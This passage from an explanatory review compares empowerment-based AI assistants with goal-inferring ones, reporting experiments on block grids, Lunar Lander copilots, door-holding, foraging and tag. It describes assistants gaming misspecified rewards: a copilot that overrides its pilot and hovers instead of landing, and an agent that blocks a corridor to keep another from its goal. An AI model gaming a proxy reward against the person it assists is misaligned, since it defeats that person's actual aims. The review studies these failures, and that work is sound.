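so it still thinks B is more likely and puts the last block on top. The person had no better move, because putting their own block on top would also have ruined shape A. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, nothing the person does can stop it from building the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling.

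Their solution has the robot assume that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have put the block on top, which would have made even the simpler robot certain. A block at the side would have left that robot only two-thirds sure, so it might have made a mistake. A person who wanted B and was thinking about the robot would therefore have chosen the top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this extra round of reasoning yields an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signalling action and the person loses nothing by sending the signal. Checking whether a game qualifies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions the person can take times the number the robot can take. The proof doesn't apply when one action is the best signal for several goals.

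The method works perfectly with a person who signals in this way, but it can do worse than the simpler robot with someone who doesn't. Suppose the person wants A 20 per cent of the time and B the rest, and always acts as if alone. The simpler robot completes the right shape whenever the goal is B, or in 80 per cent of cases. The robot that looks for signals is right every time the goal is A but only half the time when it is B, so it succeeds in 60 per cent of cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this concern. They reply that their robot is still the more responsive of the two, and so gives the person more control over the outcome.

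They describe the robot as maximally empowering because the person can get any shape built, whatever the robot believed at first. In the lever example, too, an assistant that responds to the person gives them more control. An assistant that always pulls lever 1 lets the person reach three rooms. One that pulls lever 2 after the person steps towards the fourth door, and lever 1 otherwise, lets them reach all four. The person's empowerment, measured from before that step and again counting the hall, rises from 2 bits to 2.32. An assistant rewarded for empowerment over a horizon that includes its own response would therefore have a reason to pay attention to the step, even though it never estimates the goal.

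## Does giving a person more control work better than guessing the goal?

Which approach works better depends mostly on how good the assistant's guess about the person's goal would be. Du and colleagues compared the two in 2020, using a method for increasing control that they called Assistance via Empowerment (AvE). To their knowledge, it was the first to use empowerment successfully to help real people, though other researchers had already proposed the idea for video game companions and as a replacement for the three laws of robotics. AvE is no longer the best method of its kind. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* found that it did worse than an assistant acting at random on the same kind of grid with more blocks. But the 2020 experiments still show how each approach fails.

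### Estimating control from trial runs

AvE's assistant maximises R_original + c × E_human, where E_human is the person's empowerment and c is its weight. Exact empowerment is slow to compute, so Du and colleagues estimated it in two ways.

On a small grid, the assistant samples 1,000 trajectories from the current state and counts the different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. It estimates the person's control as the logarithm of that count, which is reasonable because each move on the grid has only one possible result. The estimate can miss states that few trajectories reach, and with 1,000 trajectories it cannot exceed about 10 bits.

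Counting breaks down for something like a spacecraft, whose position varies continuously. Two runs almost never end in exactly the same place, so every run would count as a new outcome. For this case Du and colleagues use a cheap substitute:

1. Simulate N runs of T steps from the current state, choosing every action at random.
2. Record the state in which each run ends.
3. Give the assistant a bonus equal to the variance of those final states.

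They compared this bonus with the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum. Both are highest when the pendulum is upright, and both are fairly low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. They left a rigorous study of the bonus as a substitute for empowerment to later work.

Variance, the substitute, can rank situations differently from empowerment even when nothing is random, because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment depends on how many there are. If a person on a line of cells numbered 0 to 10 can reach only the two end cells, and does so equally often, the variance of their final position is 25. If they can reach all eleven cells equally often, it is only 10. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first case and 3.46 bits in the second, so an assistant rewarded for variance would choose the case with less empowerment.

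Noise is another problem. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked what would happen if a wheelchair used this bonus to help its occupant across a street. The bonus would be higher for jaywalking, because its outcomes, which include injury, vary more than those of using a pedestrian crossing, where nearly every run ends on the other side.

### A person trapped by blocks

The first experiment used the grid with heavy blocks that only the assistant can move. A simulated person tries to walk straight to a goal cell. At the start, either two blocks trap the person in a corner or four surround them in the centre. The assistant can push a block into any free neighbouring cell. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

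The competing assistant tried to infer the person's goal. It kept a probability for each goal on a list of candidates and updated these probabilities after each of the person's actions. Depending on the trial, the list contained two cells including the true goal, two cells without it, or every cell on the grid. Du and colleagues also tested an oracle, an assistant that knew the goal.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
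|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment (counting final states) | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment substitute (variance) | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

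Goal inference worked better when its list of possible goals was short and correct. It always succeeded, and when the person started at the centre, it got them to the goal in 2.57 steps on average, against 4.8 with empowerment. Some delay is expected with empowerment, because that assistant had no reason to clear the side of the grid that the person was heading for. But empowerment also always succeeded, while goal inference failed in about half the trials from the centre when the list was wrong or very long.

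The step counts leave out failed trials, so goal inference appears faster when every cell is a candidate goal (2.27 steps) than when there are two candidates (2.57 steps). The 2.27 average covers only the half of the trials in which the person reached the goal.

The choice between the methods depends partly on how often the short list contains the true goal. If it does nine times in ten, goal inference succeeds from the centre with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.955. Compared with empowerment, goal inference then saves the person about two steps on a successful trip but leaves them stuck about once in 22 trips. The saved steps may be worth that risk when the person is fetching a cup, but not when they are leaving a burning building.

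### How the inferring assistant got stuck

Nearly all the difference in success comes from one kind of failure. The assistant is wrong or unsure about the goal and pushes a block onto it. The person walks up to the block and stops in the cell beside it. Because the person is no longer moving, the assistant learns nothing more about where they want to go, so it leaves the block in place. Both stay there until the trial ends.

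An assistant that increases empowerment doesn't get stuck in this way. A block beside the person occupies a cell they could otherwise enter, so moving it raises their empowerment, and the assistant clears the goal without knowing that it is the goal. The variance substitute is less accurate and occasionally led the assistant to block the goal, which explains its 1 per cent failure rate in the corner.

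The deadlock may not be a weakness of goal inference in general, because waiting can be informative too. A person who wanted one of the open cells would have walked to it, so someone who stands beside a block probably wants the cell underneath. An assistant with an accurate model of this person could have worked that out whenever the blocked cell was on its list. Another reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked exactly how the competing assistant updated its probabilities, and the published description is a single sentence. A poor model of the person may therefore explain the 50 per cent success rate with every cell on the list. It doesn't explain the 55 per cent rate as easily, because reasoning about the two listed cells can't lead to a third. The assistant would have to notice that neither listed cell explains what the person is doing.

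A goal-inferring robot can also choose actions that lead the person to reveal their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a method that steers the interaction towards states where the person's next action best distinguishes between the possible goals. The next action of a person stuck beside a block would reveal little. The method still relies on hand-written policies for each goal, so it would not by itself handle a goal missing from the list.

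The grid also suits empowerment unusually well because any cell can be the goal, so each extra cell within the person's reach raises their chance of success. One of the reviewers made this point about both of the paper's experiments. In other settings, more empowerment may not help the person reach their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to all their possible goals, even when another interface would let them reach every goal.

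### A copilot for real players

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, the game in which Reddy and colleagues had trained a copilot on its pilots' successes and failures. Du and colleagues kept the main features of that set-up. Their copilot sees the craft's position, speed, tilt and contact with the ground, and remembers the pilot's last 20 inputs, but it can't see the landing site. At each step it chooses one of six actions, which combine the main engine (on or off) with the side thrusters (left, right or off).

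The new part is the bonus added to the copilot's ordinary reward. To calculate it at each state, the program simulates ten runs of random actions and multiplies the variance of the lander's final positions by c.

The person and the copilot control the same craft, so this bonus cannot separate the person's influence from the copilot's. It depends on what random thrusts would do from the lander's current state, so a copilot that ignored the person could earn as much of it as one that did what the person wanted. In this experiment, E_human is closer to a measure of how easy the craft is to control than of how much control the person has.

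Du and colleagues first tried the copilot with four simulated pilots. Each was a worse version of a pilot that could see the landing site and landed successfully in 58.2 per cent of games. Two were like the laggy and signalling pilots that Reddy and colleagues had used. The third gave no input, and the fourth took a wrong action with probability 0.3. Du and colleagues trained copilots for 500 games, tried every combination of copilot and pilot, and reported the best result for each pilot.

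| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no input | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Often takes a wrong action | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers but never fires the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that often took wrong actions and made almost no difference with the pilot that repeated its actions. With the steering pilot, it raised success from 2.8 to 10.8 per cent. That is barely more than the 9.7 per cent with a pilot that did nothing, so the copilot probably made little use of the steering. Reddy and colleagues' copilot, which had no empowerment bonus, had landed in 46 per cent of games with a similar pilot. So, at least for that pilot, the copilot without the bonus is a weak example of what training on success can do.

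### Twenty participants

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played the game. Each had 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each copilot. Changes in players' skill between the two sets of games could have distorted the comparison, so Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first. They did not tell participants how the two differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions, and they kept training as the participants played.

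Participants landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that received the bonus. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 percentage points, and a difference this large would very rarely occur by chance (p below 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus tended to slow and steady the lander, which gave participants more time to steer to the site. The ordinary copilot sometimes let the lander build up too much speed, or took over and carried it away from where the participant was trying to go.

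The 17 per cent is the success rate with a copilot, not for people playing alone. Du and colleagues did not report how well the same people did without help. The results show that adding the bonus improved this copilot, but not how much having a copilot helped the players.

It's also unclear how much the copilots learned from the participants. One of the reviewers doubted that 50 games could change much after 500 with a simulated pilot, and Du and colleagues did not test a copilot that stopped learning before the participants arrived. Perhaps the bonus helped because a slow, level craft is easier for anyone to fly. If so, a stronger ordinary penalty for speed and tilt might have worked too, but we can't tell from a study with only two copilots.

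Participants also rated seven statements about each copilot on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4, compared with 5.55 for the one without it. Only this difference remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons because making more comparisons increases the chance of a fluke. The correction raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.007.

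Players rated the statement closest to the method's purpose, that they had sufficient control over the lander, at 4.7 on average with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The p-value was 0.025 before the correction and 0.175 after it, so the study gives only weak evidence that people felt more in control. Some players instead said that the steadier flight came with less control over the left and right thrusters. When asked which copilot they preferred, participants gave an average answer of 4.9 in favour of the one with the bonus, and the most common answer was 7.

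### Hovering

The results depended heavily on c. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. As c increases, the copilot focuses more on keeping the lander stable. When c is too high, it overrides the pilot and hovers without ever landing.

Staying in the air is a sensible way for the copilot to earn the bonus, because a lander in the air can drift in many directions, while one close to the ground has fewer places to go. One reviewer pointed out that the variance should shrink as the craft approaches the landing site, because more of the random runs will end there. The copilot therefore loses some of its bonus when it helps the player land.

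Suppose a successful landing earns 100 points and hovering earns a bonus of 0.2 points per step. Over a game of 1,000 steps, hovering earns 200 points, so a copilot that weights later points as much as earlier ones would hover instead of landing. If the designer divides c by ten, hovering earns only 20 points and landing becomes the better choice. The right value of c depends on how much the landing is worth compared with the bonus, and the designer has to find it by trying values and checking how often the craft lands.

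The block-moving assistant never faced this conflict. Reaching the goal ended the trial, and the assistant could keep the person from the goal only by moving blocks, which would usually have lowered the person's empowerment.

### The copilot also learned from success

Like Reddy and colleagues' copilot, the one in this study was rewarded for landing at the correct site, which gave it a reason to work out where the pilot wanted to land. It could infer this from the pilot's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a copilot trained this way will implicitly try to infer the goal.

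The user study therefore tests whether an empowerment bonus improves an assistant already being trained on success. It does not show that an assistant can learn to help real people without a success signal. The hovering failure suggests that the landing reward was necessary, because a copilot trained mostly on the bonus won't land. Du and colleagues' evidence for help without that signal comes from the grid, where the person was simulated. Franzmeyer and colleagues later removed this kind of supervision from the helper's training, also with simulated agents.

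### Combining the two approaches

Du and colleagues concluded that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer the goal accurately, and they proposed a hybrid of empowerment and goal inference. In the grid deadlock, for example, such an assistant could help with the inferred goal until the person got stuck, then switch to increasing empowerment to remove the block. The researchers also suggested combining local and global planning but did not work out the details. A hybrid assistant would need a rule for when to switch, and it might have to recognise that its guess about the goal was wrong even while confident in that guess.

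The later work that comes closest is by Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*. Their helper assists someone with chores in simulated apartments, where there are 661 possible goals, such as setting a table for three. It keeps up to 20 guesses about the goal and, for each, a prediction of what the person will do next. When the person does something that a guess didn't predict, the helper discards that guess. It then scores each small thing it could do to help:

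score = (chance that it is needed × steps it saves the person) − the helper's effort − unnecessary disturbance to the home,

with a weight on each part. The helper can therefore do something useful before it knows the whole goal. In one example, it has seen the person pick up two forks and expects them to need two plates, but can't tell whether they are setting the kitchen table or the coffee table. If half its guesses favour each table, putting the plates on either one has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Handing the plates to the person is useful in both cases, so it does that.

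Puig and colleagues measured how much faster people finished with help. A helper that knew the goal gave a speedup of 1.29, which means that the person alone took 2.29 times as many steps. Their own helper beat every alternative that did not know the goal, including one inspired by empowerment, which gave only a small speedup. They took this as a sign that effective help requires goal inference. But the empowerment-inspired helper never calculated empowerment. At each step it drew 20 goals at random, regardless of what the person had been doing, and took the action most often useful for those goals. Its poor result is evidence against ignoring the person's behaviour in a home with hundreds of possible chores, and only indirectly against AvE. Puig and colleagues also tested their system with ten people, but that trial did not include the empowerment-inspired helper.

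McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, tested a different compromise, again in Lunar Lander. Their copilot suggests an action at every step, but the program uses it only if it is better than the pilot's own action for every possible landing site. If there are nine sites and the suggestion is better for eight but worse for the ninth, the program uses the pilot's action. The copilot thus prevents mistakes that would be bad wherever the pilot wanted to land, such as flipping the craft over, and otherwise does not intervene.

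Eight people landed successfully in 14 per cent of games when playing alone, 68.2 per cent with a copilot that was always active and 91.7 per cent with the selective copilot. Time ran out before the craft landed, a problem much like hovering, in 13.8 per cent of games with the always-active copilot and 0.1 per cent with the selective one. Participants also felt more in control with the selective copilot than with the always-active one.

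These figures are much higher than the 33 per cent in Du and colleagues' study, but the controls and training were different. McMahan and colleagues first trained an expert that was given the location of the landing site, then used its estimates to compare actions and its games to train the copilot. This gave their copilot much more information than AvE's copilot had. Neither their method nor that of Puig and colleagues calculated empowerment, so neither study tested the switch that Du and colleagues suggested for a person stuck beside a block.

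## Can an agent learn to help by watching alone?

AvE needs a simulator because it estimates a person's control by simulating random moves from the current state. Its Lunar Lander copilot also needed a reward for landing at the right site. Franzmeyer and colleagues asked whether an assistant could manage without either. They posted their paper in July 2021 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

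The assistant sees where the other agent moves, but not its goal, reward or actions. This restriction is realistic, since a household robot can see someone cross the room but cannot see the decisions behind the movement. In a small gridworld, the assistant learned to hold a door open from these observations alone. With other settings, it learned by the same method to stand in the other agent's way.

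The assistant has to act as well as watch. If nobody ever opens the door, the assistant can't see what the other agent does once it is open. The assistant has to try its own actions, watch how the other agent moves afterwards, and work out which actions left that agent with more choice.

### Three estimates of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate the other agent's choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice counts the different states the agent could be in n steps from now.
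- Entropic choice is the entropy of the agent's state n steps from now, H(S_{t+n} | s_t).
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the agent's next action, H(a_t | s_t).

Discrete choice ignores how likely each state is. Suppose an agent ends up in the same cell in 97 runs out of 100 and in three other cells once each. Its discrete choice is 4, the same as if it had ended up in all four cells equally often. Its entropic choice is 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even spread. Yang and colleagues describe entropic choice as a lower bound on discrete choice, but more exactly, it is a lower bound on the logarithm of discrete choice.

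Immediate choice takes the least computation of the three because it covers only one step. It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads to a different state, which is roughly true of an agent crossing open ground. Next to a wall, it overestimates entropic choice. An agent in a narrow corridor might choose at random between staying still and moving in each of four directions, which gives an immediate choice of 2.32 bits. But two of those moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, so the entropy of its next position is only 1.37 bits.

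To estimate choice from observation, the assistant needs to know how often each state follows another. If the agent has been in a position 50 times and from there moved right 30 times, moved up 15 times and stayed put 5 times, the estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the one-step entropic choice is about 1.3 bits. Applying such probabilities repeatedly gives the distribution of states n steps ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the assistant stays still during these steps, so when it is standing on a door switch, the estimate is calculated as if the door stays open.

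### Leaving out the assistant's own movements

The state of the environment includes the assistant as well as the agent it is helping, so an assistant rewarded for the entropy of the whole future state can get more reward by moving at random. Suppose the other agent is equally likely to move to any of four cells, which gives 2 bits of entropy. If the assistant also steps left or right with equal probability, it raises the total to 3 bits without helping the other agent.

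Measuring only the other agent's position doesn't close the loophole. If an agent always walks through a door when it is open and waits when it is shut, an assistant that opens the door on a coin toss creates 1 bit of uncertainty about the agent's next position. Yet the agent has less control than it would if the door stayed open.

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the estimate on the assistant's own actions over the same n steps:

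entropic choice = H(S_{t+n} | A_assistant, s_t) = H(S_{t+n}, A_assistant | s_t) − H(A_assistant | s_t).

In the second form, the first term is the uncertainty about the future state and the assistant's actions together, and the second term subtracts the part that comes from the assistant's actions. In the first example, the result is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the same as if the assistant had stood still. In the coin-toss example, it is zero, because anyone who knows whether the assistant opened the door also knows where the agent went.

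The correction covers only the assistant, so if a third agent opens and shuts the door at random, the 1 bit of uncertainty remains and still counts as choice. Yang and colleagues point out that the estimates assume the agent's future states depend only on its own actions, an assumption that fails when another agent is present.

### Holding the door

The first test uses a small grid divided in two by a wall with a door. The assisted agent starts on one side, and its goal, an apple, is on the other. The door is open only while the assistant stands on a switch that the assisted agent can't operate, so to help, the assistant has to walk to the switch and stay there.

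Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the assisted agent to fetch the apple while the assistant moved at random. They then froze the assisted agent's policy and trained the assistant to maximise the discounted sum of that agent's choice. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps for estimating choice, and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 for the assistant's reward.

With a long enough horizon and the higher discount factor, the assistant went to the switch and stayed there, and the other agent got the apple. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, the assistant did nothing useful. The discrete and entropic measures of choice led to the same behaviour.

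Both settings matter. With a horizon of one step, opening the door changes the estimate only when the other agent is next to it, because from anywhere else that agent can reach the same few cells in one step whether the door is open or shut. With a 12-step horizon, the estimate includes cells beyond the door even when the agent is much further away.

The discount factor matters because the assistant has to walk to the switch before it gains anything. If the walk takes four steps, the resulting increase in the other agent's choice counts for 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 of its full value with a discount factor of 0.7, but only 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 with a discount factor of 0.1. In principle, the assistant would still walk to the switch for the smaller gain if it had nothing else to gain, but small changes in the other agent's choice along the way, or small errors in what the assistant has learned, can easily outweigh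 it.

The assisted agent also had a chance to learn that the door led to an apple, because the assistant moved at random during the first stage of training and sometimes stood on the switch. Someone who had long ago given up on the door might not walk through when it opened. An assistant that learned from their movements would then estimate little benefit from holding the switch.

### Blocking the corridor

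In the second test, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow dead end. The assisted agent can reach it without help, so the assistant only has to stay out of the way. With a short horizon and the higher discount factor, the assistant instead walked to the entrance of the dead end and stood there, and the assisted agent never reached the apple.

The assistant had learned a good way to maximise the reward it was given. For example, a grid might have 20 free cells, 17 in a room and 3 in a dead-end corridor, with no two agents allowed to share a cell. With a one-step horizon, an agent in the middle of the room has a discrete choice of 5, because it can stay or step in four directions. Inside the corridor it has 3, and at the far end, where the apple is, it has 2. The assistant gets less reward for each step the agent spends near the apple, so it keeps the agent in the room.

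If the horizon is long enough for the agent to get from any free cell to any other, entering the corridor no longer lowers its choice, because it has time to walk out again. The agent can reach the other 19 cells if the assistant stands in a corner of the room, but only the 17 in the room if the assistant stands in the first cell of the corridor. Blocking now lowers the reward, and with a long horizon and the higher discount factor, Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant moved to a distant cell and left the path clear.

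The same combination of settings therefore worked in both tests. AvE, which Franzmeyer and colleagues ran for comparison, failed at least one test at each of the three horizons. They regard choosing n and γ as an ordinary part of training, similar to tuning the parameter that controls randomness in some other reinforcement learning methods.

Franzmeyer and colleagues could tell which settings were good because they knew where the apple was and could check whether the agent reached it. Someone who deploys an assistant because nobody knows the person's goal can't run that check. They could test the settings in other environments with known goals, but the right horizon depends on the layout. A horizon of 12 steps is plenty for a corridor of three cells, but an agent at the far end of a thirty-cell corridor couldn't get out in that time, so the assistant would again have a reason to keep it away.

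### Gathering apples together

The gridworld tests were small enough for the assistant to estimate everything from observed transitions. For larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues switched to immediate choice.

The third test uses level-based foraging, a game in which agents gather apples on a grid. In this version, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a pair of foragers that shared the reward, then froze the policy of one and paired that forager with a new partner. The new partner's only reward was the forager's immediate choice, so it earned nothing for collecting apples.

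By the end of training, the forager collected almost as many apples with this partner as with one trained on the true reward, and far more than with partners that had not learned to help. So an assistant can learn to coordinate with another agent on a task it was never rewarded for.

Why the method works is less obvious here than in the door task, where opening a door gives someone more places to go. If a partner is already in position beside an apple, a skilled forager should have one clearly best move, and an agent that is sure of its next move has low immediate choice. Yet Franzmeyer and colleagues report that the forager's immediate choice and reward rose together over training. This supports using immediate choice in this game, but we can't tell from it in which other games the two would rise together.

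This experiment also departs from learning by observation. To test the objective separately from the quality of the estimates, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the partner's reward directly from the forager's policy, using the exact probability that the policy gave to each action. An assistant for people would have to estimate these probabilities from behaviour. Counting actions works with 50 visits to a grid cell, but in a large environment the assistant may see each state only once, which is too few for counting to work.

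### Protecting a runner

The last test is a game of tag in a continuous arena. Pursuers earn a reward for catching a runner, who loses points when caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained both sides, froze their policies and added three protectors. The protectors were rewarded according to the runner's immediate choice, again computed from the runner's trained policy. They also received a small penalty for leaving the arena, so part of their reward was hand-written.

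The pursuers caught the runner less often with these protectors than with none, with protectors that moved at random, or with protectors trained only on the penalty for leaving. They also caught it less often than with protectors trained on the true reward, which was a large penalty for each catch.

Protection might raise immediate choice. For example, a runner with a pursuer close behind has one good direction of escape. If it takes that direction with probability 0.9 and splits the rest evenly over four other actions, its immediate choice is 0.67 bits. A runner that nobody is chasing may be indifferent between all five actions, which gives 2.32 bits. Protectors that keep the pursuers at a distance therefore earn more reward. Protectors would also earn more by making a runner unsure of a route it had good reason to take, since immediate choice depends only on how undecided the runner is.

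Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the stand-in beat the true reward because it was easier to learn from. The protectors trained on the true reward received a signal only when a pursuer caught the runner, and then had to work out which of their earlier moves had been at fault. The protectors trained on choice received a number at every step, and it began to fall as soon as a pursuer closed in. If this explanation is right, a true reward with more frequent feedback, such as the distance to the nearest pursuer, might work as well as choice. The result is good evidence that choice is a convenient training signal, but much weaker evidence that it is a better aim than the runner's safety.

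None of the four experiments involved people. The assisted agents were programs that had already learned their tasks, and in the foraging and tag games their policies stayed fixed. A person would learn the assistant's habits and adapt to them. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the gridworld with both agents learning together, so fixed policies are less of a concern there.

### Later work on helping other agents

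Two later papers use parts of this approach, but neither repeats the attempt to learn from observation. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained assistants on discrete choice and entropic choice, but calculated both by simulating a user who moves at random. Their assistants also learned to block a hallway, this time with a box, though the hallway mattered to a bystander rather than to the person the assistant served.

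Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, return to empowerment itself. Each agent can follow one of two policies: an egoistic policy, which maximises its own empowerment, or an altruistic one, which maximises the empowerment of another agent that the designer names. They treat an agent's actions as a signal and everyone else's as interference. If the outcome is a single number and the signal and interference both follow bell curves, empowerment is

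½ log₂(1 + variance due to the agent's own actions / variance due to everything else).

With variances of 3 and 1, empowerment is 1 bit. If other agents' interference raises the second variance to 3, empowerment falls to 0.5 bits. Without a correction for the interference, entropic choice would rise by about 0.29 bits, because it counts only the total spread. The empowerment formula subtracts interference from any agent, whereas Franzmeyer and colleagues' correction removes only the assistant's share. However, Shah and colleagues' method needs a known model of how every agent's actions affect the environment, a requirement Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted to avoid.

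Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent applies torque at its own hinge, and its empowerment measures how much it can influence its own angle. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the other down through the tendon. When the right pendulum was altruistic towards the left, the left one got upright over a much wider range of strengths than when both were egoistic. The stronger the right pendulum was, the weaker the left one could be and still get upright.

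They also simulated a flock of 100 agents in which 99 maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose. The other 99 gave up their own freedom to choose a heading and lined up with one another, which let the leader differ from them by moving in the opposite direction.

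## Can control be estimated in larger environments?

Shah and colleagues could calculate the empowerment of a flock's leader because they knew exactly how every agent's actions affected the others. An assistant in a kitchen or an office has no exact model of these effects. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need one. Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) estimates a person's control from recordings of what the person did and what happened afterwards.

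### Why exact calculation breaks down

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to store a probability for every possible sequence of actions. An agent that can stay still or move in four directions has 5ⁿ sequences of n actions, as Salge and colleagues point out. That is 3,125 sequences for five steps, about 9.8 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. The calculation also treats each state as a separate problem, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains, so it must be repeated whenever anything moves. An assistant in training passes through many states and needs a reward in each.

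The number of states grows quickly too. On a 5 × 5 grid, there are 6,900 ways to arrange a person and two identical blocks. With ten blocks there are about 49 million.

AvE uses random trial runs to avoid the long list of sequences, but random moves rarely add up to purposeful behaviour. For example, a person who wants to reach a cell ten steps away in a straight line walks directly there, but ten random moves end there only about once in 9.8 million tries. A сet of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss the cell, so the assistant gets no credit for making it reachable. Methods that train an agent to have many distinct skills have a similar problem, because they must try out many skills from every state they evaluate. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) replaces those trials with a learned model that predicts a compressed description of the outcome.

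Another shortcut works for smooth physical systems, assuming that small changes in the actions have proportional effects on the outcome and that the noise follows a bell curve. The capacity can then be calculated with a known method called water-filling, which divides a limited amount of effort among the directions in which actions have the most effect. Shah and colleagues used this for their pendulums and flock. The method is fast, but it is less suited to environments with locked doors, because small changes to someone's movements in front of a locked door don't show what they could do in the room behind it.

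### Learning from what people did

ESR estimates effective empowerment instead of the maximum. Effective empowerment is the discounted sum of the mutual information I(a_H; s⁺ | s), where a_H is the person's action and s⁺ is the state k steps later. The probability of each k is proportional to γᵏ, so the delay averages about ten steps when γ = 0.9.

Mutual information is an average of log ratios:

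I(a_H; s⁺ | s) = average of log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s) ].

The fraction is the probability of the later state given what the person just did, divided by its probability without that knowledge. Both probabilities are hard to estimate in a large environment, but the assistant needs only their ratio.

Neural networks learn three representations, each a list of numbers (100 of them in the gridworld experiments):

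- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action;
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the same moment without the person's action;
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

To score how well a moment and a later state fit together, the program takes the inner product of their lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It learns the representations from batches of N recorded moments, each paired with a state that came later in the same recording. For moment i, training increases

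log [ exp(φᵢ · ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φᵢ · ψⱼ) ],

which is largest when the true later state scores far above the N − 1 later states taken from other moments. This is a contrastive loss, so called because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. Training also runs the comparison in reverse, picking out the right starting moment for a given later state, and does all of this for φ′ as well.

A state that turns up often after everything is a poor clue to what came before it. After perfect training, the scores therefore measure how much more likely a later state is than usual:

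φ · ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺) ] − c₁

φ′ · ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺) ] − c₂

When the program subtracts the second score from the first, the term P(s⁺) cancels:

(φ − φ′) · ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ] + c₂ − c₁.

The left-hand side is the assistant's reward. Apart from the constants, its average is the mutual information.

### The subtraction in numbers

Suppose a person stands between a kitchen and a garden and steps left or right equally often. After a step left, they are later in the kitchen with probability 0.8 and in the garden with probability 0.2. After a step right, these probabilities are reversed. Across all the recordings, the kitchen makes up 10 per cent of later states.

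The person steps left and is later in the kitchen. Without the constants, the first score is log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. The second is log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.32 bits, because someone who hadn't seen the step would give the kitchen a probability of 0.5. The reward is the difference, 0.68 bits. The kitchen's overall share of 10 per cent cancels in the subtraction, so any other share would give the same reward.

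If the person steps left and ends up in the garden, the reward is log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ −1.32 bits. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits, which is the mutual information between the step and the room. Suppose boxes in the way make the person equally likely to end up in either room, whichever way they step. Both scores are then the same and the reward is zero, so an assistant that can move the boxes gets more reward by moving them.

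Myers and colleagues note that the constants don't affect which behaviour is best. The reversed comparison helps make this true. With the forward comparison alone, training could add any number to all the scores for one starting moment without changing which later state scored highest, so the leftover term could differ between states. Even a true constant is harmless only if every episode lasts equally long. If an episode ends when the person reaches their goal, a positive constant rewards the assistant for each step of delay.

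The estimate also relies on people with different goals taking different actions in the same state. If the state included the goal, a skilled person's next action would be almost completely predictable, so the reward would be close to zero.

In each training cycle, the assistant acts alongside the person, the program stores the recording and updates the representations, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's policy to the new reward. On the block grid, leaving the assistant's action out of the representations made learning harder, especially with many blocks, probably because the assistant's moves then looked like noise. An assistant trained to maximize only the next step's reward also did much worse there than one with a discount factor of 0.9.

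### More blocks

Myers and colleagues first tried ESR on the block grid that Du and colleagues had used, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. They ran each condition 20 times and compared ESR with AvE, with Du and colleagues' goal-inference method and with a method that inferred a reward function from the person's behaviour.

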